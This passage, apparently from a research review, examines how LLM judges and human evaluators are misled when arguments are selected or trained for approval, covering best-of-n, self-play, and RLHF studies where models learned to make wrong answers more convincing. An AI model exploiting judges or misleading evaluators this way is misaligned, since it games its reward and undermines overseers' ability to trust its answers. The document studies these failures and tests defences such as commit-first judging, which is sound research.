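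Wrong drafts also tend to be wrong in the same way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n drafts are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

summed over the different wrong answers. If six drafts of the bat-and-ball problem are wrong, with five saying 10 cents and one saying 15, C is 20/30, or 67%.

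Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which kept everything else about each model the same. With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, C for the smaller model rose from 65% to 77%. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the drafts were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The remaining mistakes were harder to detect from disagreement between drafts.

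Shared errors limit what extra drafts can add to a majority vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight drafts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of drafts is worth more than 3.3. Telling the drafts to use different strategies, such as working backwards, did not solve the problem. Voting can even do harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested it on GPQA-Diamond with two small models, and Althoubi reports that it lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one and 66% for the other.

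Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, almost twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges from seven model families is equivalent to about two independent judges.

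A majority can therefore overrule a group member that has the correct answer. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. If one correct model were enough for the group to answer correctly, as Laughlin found it could be on demonstrable problems, the group would score 98.4%. The best case for choosing by argument instead of by vote is that a judge who recognised the one sound argument could choose it over 14 others. But the judge would need to know enough law to recognise it, and a model judge may make the same mistake as the majority.

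### Arguing for and against its own beliefs

Perkins's students argued mostly for their own side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They first measured the beliefs of four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking for opinions on 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed consistent when the wording changed.

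The models then debated these questions in pairs, with three turns each, before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main comparison, each model argued both sides. Carro and colleagues turned the wins and losses into ratings like those used in chess. All four models had higher ratings and won more often in consultancy when they defended what they believed.

A separate test suggested the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared two arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one supporting that model's belief and one opposing it. GPT-5-chat more often picked the opposing argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

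The two results differ because they measure different things. A debate win shows which side the judge accepted, which depends on the judge's existing opinion as well as on the arguments. In the debates where both models argued both sides, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. The judge, Haiku, may well have shared many of the debaters' opinions, since they are all chatbots trained in similar ways. If so, a model arguing for its own belief would often win because the judge already agreed. Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's beliefs separately, so their design can't show how much of the advantage came from better arguing.

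The comparison of single arguments measures qualities of the writing, and GPT-5-chat did not have to judge which side was right. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far this explanation applies to models. The less popular side of a question may also need more explanation.

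Neither measure can show whether an argument was correct, because the questions had no agreed answers. Together they show that models can argue fluently for positions they don't hold, and that a judge who scores clarity and evidence may rank arguments differently from one who decides which side is right. The models also often chose to defend the judge's side when told that the judge, given its character, would probably disagree with them.

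### Where models differ from people

A person caught misleading others may not be believed next time, but in best-of-n, an error in one draft doesn't make the judge trust the next one less. If the judge spots the error, the system discards the draft and writes another. If the judge misses it, the system selects the draft. Training can penalize errors, but only those the judge notices.

Models' apparent biases may also have different causes from people's. Tsui traced the blind spot to training data with almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake. Training on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%.

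Best-of-n also lacks the discussion that made human groups successful. No draft is written in reply to another, and the judge normally can't ask questions. The closest human comparison is therefore Trouche's printed arguments rather than the group discussions, which were more successful.

### Four predictions

Below are four predictions about where selecting arguments by persuasiveness should succeed or fail with models. They are inferences from the human research, adjusted for these differences.

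**A model that selects among its own rationales will miss the errors they share.** Human groups in which everyone started out wrong seldom found the right answer, and a model is in a worse position because, when judging its drafts, it is prone to the same error it made in writing them. Jin and colleagues let models check and revise their answers to medical questions over five rounds. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, and at most 6% were corrected. The model needs something when judging that it lacked when drafting. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists ways to provide this without changing the model, such as pointing it to a specific disagreement between drafts or having it look up a source.

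**Selection will work best where a correct argument can demonstrate its answer to the judge.** This fits Lu and colleagues' results, in which judges improved accuracy more on mathematics, logic and Sudoku than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as finding it. The judge's ability matters too, since the judge has to be able to follow the proof.

**Hearing only one side will mislead judges more than hearing both.** People who hear only one side tend to become more confident in it, whether or not it is right, and an opponent can point out what that side left out. Jin and colleagues found some support for this when they used a rival answer to decide which detail of an image to check. The check caught 24% of the wrong answers that models had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones. Independent drafts may all contain the same mistake, so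 it may be necessary to assign a model to argue the other side.

**A judge that first forms its own answer will be harder to mislead.** This claim has the weakest support in the human research, where people who resisted bad arguments had usually understood the problem rather than just committing to an answer. It should hold mainly for judges that can solve the problem themselves or that make different mistakes from the author. A model judging its own drafts will often start by repeating their error, as Jin's models did 79% of the time, and then find that the drafts agree with its answer.

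## What happens when a model judge picks the most convincing answer?

Zhou tested whether a model judge is harder to mislead if it first commits to its own answer, and measured how often the judge is wrong when it doesn't. In each experiment, a judge without an answer key accepted or rejected a model's answers, while a hidden check recorded which were right.

### Sixteen programs per problem

In the experiment closest to ordinary best-of-n, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. The same model then judged each program by reading it, without seeing the unit tests. Zhou ran all 1,920 programs against those tests, which check whether a program produces the expected outputs.

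When the judge chose from 16 programs per problem instead of being given one, its acceptance rate rose from about 47% to about 88%, but the share of programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the two rates grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points.

Part of the rise in acceptance is simple arithmetic. Zhou picked at random among the programs the judge accepted, so the choice counts as accepted whenever the judge accepts at least one of the 16. The tiny gain in accuracy is harder to explain, because the judge wasn't guessing. In an audit of single programs from the same model, it accepted about 88% of working programs and 44.5% of faulty ones. About 30% of the programs worked, so the share of accepted programs that worked was

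0.30 × 0.88 / (0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.445) ≈ 46%.

Best-of-16 fell far short of that, probably because the judge was better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling good programs from bad ones. Nearly every program works on an easy problem and nearly none work on a hard one, so a judge that accepts more programs on easy problems will be fairly accurate overall. But it can't help much in choosing among 16 attempts at the same problem.

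Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well GPT-5, acting as a judge, could pick the best of four responses to the same prompt. The data covered 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores for quality across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have given.

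Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. When Landesberg asked it which of two responses was better, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same responses separately. Like the adults in Barchfeld and Sodian's study, GPT-5 was better at comparing than at grading. However, some pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier, and the advantage of direct comparison was less consistent with four responses.

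Choosing from a larger set is also harder than choosing from a pair. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of AI research agents picked the verified work less reliably when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one at a time. Some drop is inevitable because the verified work has to outscore every alternative, including the one whose flaws the judge is worst at detecting.

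### Training on the judge's approval

Zhou also trained a slightly larger model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts. The model answered each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems four times and judged its answers. The training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. This is a form of self-play, in which a model is meant to improve using only its own output.

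After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The formula for the judge–truth gap in the first section shows what changed. To derive it, let a be the accuracy, f the false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

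acceptance rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, and the gap was 51 points. In one of Zhou's three training runs, f rose to 0.906 while a and m hardly moved, and the gap grew to about 72 points. Nearly all the growth therefore came from the judge accepting a larger share of wrong answers. After training, the gap averaged 73.5 points across the three runs.

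Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, Zhou checked whether training had made the judge more lenient. On a subset of 128 questions, the judge from before training accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterward, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers this judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so padding does not explain the increase.

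Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers for matching the known solution. The gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by three. In the matching comparison, rewarding the judge's approval had raised acceptance by 14 points without improving accuracy. So the reward, not the training method, inflated acceptance. But the control also shows that even a perfect reward could add only three points of accuracy here, so the flat accuracy under self-play is weaker evidence against self-play than the growing gap is.

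The size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and requiring a fixed format with a short record of its steps. With reasoning allowed, accuracy on a related set of problems was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the model gave far fewer of them. The model was right 89% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy.

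All the models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the effect varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the self-play with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the gap widened in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two. The experiments show that training on approval can make errors more convincing without making answers better, but not how often this happens with stronger models that reason before they answer.

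### Why a panel of judges accepted the same errors

One remedy is to accept an answer only if judges from different model families all accept it. Zhou tried this with the answers from the self-play experiment. The last row below is the product of the three judges' separate acceptance rates, which would be the panel's rate if their mistakes were independent.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
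|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the author) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |
| Three independent judges | 24% | 47% |

Before training, the judges' shared mistakes made the panel almost twice as lenient as independent judges would have been. After training, shared mistakes mattered less because two of the three judges accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers. By then, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone.

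Zhou gives a general argument that voting can't fix this. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. The same is then true of any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept never hurts an answer, such as majority or unanimity. Once training produces errors plausible enough for every judge to accept, all such rules accept them. A panel needs at least one judge that rejects these errors on grounds other than how they look, such as having worked out the answer itself.

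The assumption that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility is a simplification, but a further test supports it. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the training reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that had no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% compared with 56% before. The model had learned errors that worked on at least one judge it had never trained against, and perhaps on judges in general.

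### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer when in doubt. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers written after training. In commit-first judging, the judge must write its own answer before comparing, and it accepts the other answer only if the two match. With this rule, the same judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers on the 128-question subset, even though it could see the answer it was judging the whole time. Its own answers were right 97% of the time.

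This works because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on the full test. With the instruction to solve the problem first, the judge's false-positive rate was ten times that high, so it can't have been solving the problems independently. The answer it was shown influenced its own solution, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

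Commit-first judging prevented inflation equally well when used as a training reward. In one version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but accuracy still didn't improve.

These results are weaker evidence about choosing arguments than they seem. The matching rule removes persuasiveness from the decision, because once the judge has its own answer, nothing in the other argument can change the verdict. And a judge that solves 93% of the problems could just give its own answers instead of choosing among those of a model that solves 20%. Zhou found that seeing a finished answer can stop a model from using knowledge it has.

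The coding problems are a more realistic test because the judges couldn't solve most of them easily. Zhou had the judges work out a solution before judging the same 16 programs for each problem.

| Judge | Gap with ordinary judging | Gap with commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

The smaller judge did worse when it compared programs with its own solutions, because most of those solutions were wrong. The larger judge improved, but a gap of more than 20 points remained, and a judge with 14 billion parameters did no better.

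*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a similar split in a system that repeatedly generates candidates and keeps the ones a judge prefers. When the judge's own answer was right, its preferences no longer diverged from true correctness. On a task where its answer was wrong, more candidates diverged than under the original way of judging (50 and 75 in two runs, up from 37 and 41). In one of those runs, the candidates ended up with a correctness score of 0.667, the same as the judge's own answer. In the other they scored higher, so the judge's answer doesn't strictly limit the candidates' correctness when the match between answers is looser.

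Commit-first judging has a drawback that neither experiment measures. Many people in Trouche's experiments gave up a wrong answer after reading a correct argument. A commit-first judge that starts with "10 cents" can't do this, because it will accept drafts A and B and reject the equation in draft C, however clear the equation is. Since the rule stops both good and bad arguments from changing the judge's answer, it makes sense only if the judge finds the right answer more reliably than it recognises one.

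### An explanation lowers the bar

Zhou's judges saw whatever answers and reasoning the model wrote, so the answers and the arguments changed together. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer fixed and changes only the explanation. Its benchmark, JUPE, has questions about medical scans, charts and other images, each with one candidate answer. The main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Fourteen models judged each answer alone and then with different explanations, all written by GPT-5.4 mini.

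| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Adding a plain explanation to a wrong answer made a model judge 12.7 percentage points less likely to reject it, and deliberate persuasion did no better. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, from expert endorsement to threats. Three models rated how rhetorical each technique's arguments were, and the ratings did not correlate with how well the technique worked. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, cut rejections by 15.2 points, while packing in information, the least rhetorical, cut them by 14.4.

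The important factor seems to be whether the text supports the answer. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation written for a different question, all 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer. Generic filler about "key visual elements" also made them slightly stricter on average.

The explanations helped correct answers about as much as wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two possible reasons for such a change. Discriminability is how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion is how much it takes for the judge to accept any answer. If w is the share of wrong answers rejected, k the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then

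discriminability = z(w) − z(k)

criterion = ½ [z(w) + z(k)].

A judge with a lower criterion accepts answers more readily. With the average rates in the table, a plain explanation lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84, while discriminability goes from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues did the calculation for each judge separately, the criterion fell by an average of 0.39 and discriminability showed no clear change.

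This is evidence against the idea that the truth is easier to argue for. If correct answers had come with noticeably better explanations, reading them should have helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, it gave them almost no help. Overall accuracy would not have shown this, because it fell by less than two points as the judges accepted more answers of both kinds.

The harm from a shift in the criterion depends on how the judge is used. Suppose the judge of the bat-and-ball drafts lowers its passing threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which has the same effect as adding 0.2 to every score. Draft A, at 0.35, now passes, and the false-positive rate doubles from 50% to 100%. If developers are using the judge to filter training data, twice as many wrong answers enter the data. But best-of-4 still returns draft B, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. JUPE therefore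 shows that explanations weaken judges as filters, but not that they weaken best-of-n.

Explanations might still change the ranking. Equal score increases preserve it only if the scale has room for them, and a judge that gives everything near-top marks will produce ties. More importantly, real explanations raise scores by different amounts, and best-of-n favours the ones that raise them most. Cai and colleagues didn't select the most effective explanation for each answer, so their results don't show how those explanations would affect the ranking.

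The effect also varied widely between judges. Explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points among the eight open models, but two of the six proprietary models rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from 28.1% to 38.5% with plain explanations and also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations helped it. On a separate set of images, though, it accepted more wrong answers. All the proprietary judges ran at the lowest reasoning settings available, and on average the 14 judges could answer only 52% of the questions themselves. But lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the effect. On 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still cut the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

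Cai and colleagues also told ten judges to work out their own answer before checking the candidate. This raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% in relative terms, far less than in Zhou's experiment, probably because nothing made these judges write their answer down or base the verdict on it. A similar instruction had failed in Zhou's experiment too. Asking the judge to be conservative worked better, raising rejections by 25%.

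### Gains with a rubric

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for best-of-n. Two small models wrote up to 40 answers to each of 400 open-ended questions in medicine and science. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the highest-scoring one. When the judge chose from four answers, the chosen answer's grade was on average 7.8 points higher than a single answer's. When it chose from 40, the difference was 17.2 points. Selection improved the grade in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge, subject and number of answers. There was no sign of the decline that can occur in large batches when wrong answers get high scores.

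However, the judge could use more than persuasiveness to choose, because it saw a rubric for each question that listed the points a good answer should contain and the mistakes that should lose marks. The grader then used the same rubric, so the result mainly shows that the judge could apply it, not that the judge could decide what to believe without one. No doctor or scientist graded the selected answers. One of the two judges also belongs to the same model family as the grader, so an answer that exploited a weakness they shared would have counted as an improvement.

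A rubric doesn't guarantee good selection either. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the judge use the same rubric as before to score unfinished answers, and kept only the most promising ones. The judge therefore had to predict how each answer would turn out. With four continuations at each step, this lowered the grade of one model's science answers from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 45.7, depending on the judge. Keeping more of the unfinished answers recovered most of the loss.

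### Legal and moral arguments

Courts often decide questions on which competent experts disagree, so there is no agreed correct answer to check a judge's decision against. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 such cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one real judge had dissented in each case. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups read one argument from each side and decided the case.

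Persuasive skill affected the verdicts of all 20 judges. The better advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. Because the models were assigned sides at random, a judge that ignored argument quality would have given each advocate about half the wins.

Suttle and Lillis then asked whether the content of the arguments mattered or only their presentation. They had the same model argue against itself, giving one copy a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates and four judges. If the summaries had made no difference, this would happen by chance only 1 time in 256. Content therefore influenced the judges, but the effect was small, so other factors evidently mattered a lot too. Win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was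 statistically significant alone.

Reversing the order of the arguments also changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The worst result came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had looked like one of the hardest judges to persuade. It seems to have been unable to tell which argument was better, so a good advocate gained little. When given only an argument against its initial decision, it changed that decision 82% of the time, compared with under 20% for GPT-5.1. A low rate of persuasion can therefore mean either that a judge is independent or that it is unable to tell which argument is better.

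Human judgments did little to settle which arguments were better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, but the model judges ranked GPT-4o's last and neither graduate did.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether rewarding good arguments leads to better moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, such as *Les Misérables*, and had a small Gemma model write eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. The model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders and received a reward for the ones it preferred.

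The judge was reasonably good at recognising arguments people consider strong. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it gave a consistent verdict, and 93.3% of the time when the human preference was strongest. The training still didn't work, which suggests that recognising good arguments is not enough.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
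|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives only indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment did not improve. It used "must" and "should" much more often in its arguments and conceded less to the other side. It did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with a clearly correct answer. When the researchers presented the same dispute from each person's point of view, the model still sided with the narrator both times in nearly half the cases.

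The design may have made success unlikely. Each argument had to follow an assigned viewpoint, so the training could reward the best utilitarian argument, for example, but not the choice of a better viewpoint. This is close to fixed-answer selection. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained each version of the model only once, and the three-point loss on fables is small. But two variants of the training both increased consistency without improving judgment, which makes a fluke less likely.

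### What the judge has besides the argument

Selection worked best when the judge had a standard that whoever wrote the argument couldn't influence. Zhang's judges had a rubric, and Zhou's successful judges had their own correct solutions. The judges that did worst had only the text they were judging, or their own wrong solution.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) compared both conditions using the same judge and candidates. On 30 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the judge chose among four answers. With full authority, it was right on three questions (10%), compared with four (13%) for taking the first answer and six (20%) for a majority vote. When it could overrule the default only if the evidence met a fixed requirement, eight answers (27%) were correct. Counts this small are weak evidence on their own, but the differences are in the same direction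 as in the larger experiments.

A judge doesn't always need an outside standard. Lu and colleagues found that judges without answer keys improved accuracy on mathematics and logic, where the argument itself can contain the proof. Zhou's mathematics experiment may have removed this advantage by suppressing the model's reasoning, since a brief record of the steps gives the judge little evidence that a correct answer is correct. That would also explain why the judge did so poorly on problems it could solve.

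Even a well-informed judge can't help with selection unless it can rank answers to the same question. The usual tests don't measure this. Zhou's coding judge accepted working programs twice as often as faulty ones, yet its choices were barely better than chance. Landesberg recommends testing judges on the choice they will actually make, by having them pick from several responses to each question with a known answer and comparing their picks with random ones.

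## Do persuasive model arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Model judges often go wrong because they make the same mistakes as the argument's author. People might do better. People who had solved a puzzle resisted Trouche's printed arguments for wrong answers, but those arguments had not been chosen for their persuasiveness.

Few researchers have selected a model's most convincing arguments and then shown them to people. Outside the research on debate, only one of six recent projects sampled several replies from a model and kept the most persuasive. Another trained a model on approval, which should also make its arguments more persuasive. The other four compared different wordings, kinds of explanation or advisers, without selecting among arguments.

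### Selecting the replies that change minds

The project that selected replies is also by far the largest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on political issues. They measured persuasion by comparing people's opinions after the conversation, on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group.

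A reward model trained on actual opinion changes in 56,283 conversations predicted how far each reply would move the other person's opinion. The system used best-of-n selection at every turn, sampling at least 12 replies and sending the one with the highest prediction.

Selection made two open models more persuasive, by 2.3 points on average. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies to the same message are more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

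Much of the persuasion seems to have come from information. The most effective of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it just to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and selection increased the number of such claims in the open models' conversations.

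Hackenburg and colleagues then assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People had little chance to notice inaccurate claims, because one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given the fact-based prompt, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

The result applies mainly to choosing among arguments for the same answer, since the model's position never changed. The most persuasive argument for a position may contain more errors than an ordinary one, so a developer who keeps the most convincing rationale for a known correct answer could still be adding false statements to the training data.

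The result doesn't show that open-answer selection favours wrong answers. Many political questions have no agreed right answer, and the system never chose between replies that defended different positions. The finding on accuracy also covers several methods of prompting and training, so it doesn't show how much selection alone reduces accuracy.

### Training a model on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can put the same pressure on a model during training. The best-known test with people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on two tasks and had people check their answers from before and after training.

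In the first task, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another used a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Training rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

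The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written what.

| Setting | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
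| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness hardly changed. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They put in at least as much effort after training as before, since they still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs.

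The evaluators' comments suggest that training made arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented or selective evidence more believable. Before training, such an argument might cite irrelevant evidence or start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its evaluator rejected it because the mistake was easy to find.

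Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize true correctness, as Zhou did in the self-play experiment. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed reward. Wen and colleagues concluded that the flawed reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses, and that this could happen under standard RLHF without any developer intending it.

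### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in this work's code while trying to build on it. The training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it rated about 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened versions. The reward model did not receive the story at all.

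The model therefore had little chance of working out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one. It could still reward an argument that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They fixed one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

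The original authors replied that they had left out the story deliberately. They argued that real evaluators with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates their situation. They also said that common training software shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about where intended deception ends and unintended deception begins. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper presented the training as standard and never mentioned these choices. They also noted that the judges in the earlier debate research cited as a precedent had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

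The critics are right that this was an unusual way to train a model, since a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide story text from both the model and its judge. But when the critics cut the text again and kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer well, though the small fall in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or on having it answer before reasoning.

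The critics also did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time might still give more convincing arguments for its wrong answers than before, but the damage would be smaller because only 28% of its answers would be wrong.

The programming result is less affected because the reward came from running real tests. However, the training program truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Nobody has retrained that model with the full descriptions.

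Neither side disputes the evaluators' verdicts. A model trained to satisfy a judge who couldn't check the facts became better at misleading people who could check them but had only a few minutes. This result is relevant to any system that selects arguments using a judge who sees only the argument. The study is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

### Persuasive wording and plain explanations

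Most people see a single answer from a model with a single explanation that nobody chose from a batch. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive wording affects how well people use such answers in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In their preregistered experiment, 320 people each made 20 judgments about either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They learned the right answer after each judgment.

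Every participant saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of them saw only the prediction, and the others also saw one explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but they found no significant difference between the four groups.

People who saw neutral explanations followed the prediction significantly more often than those who saw none. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar effect that narrowly missed significance, and extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone. Measured by acceptance, the neutral explanations were the most persuasive. Cai and colleagues similarly found that plain explanations worked as well as rhetoric on model judges.

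In an exploratory analysis, people with explanations relied more on both right and wrong predictions, and wrong ones accounted for much of the increase. This helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. When a prediction is right 70% of the time, following it more often should normally pay off. If reliance rises by 5 points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points.

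Reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones to cancel the gain completely. However, the experiment could easily have missed a 2-point gain, so it doesn't show that explanations had no effect on accuracy.

### Reasons for and against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

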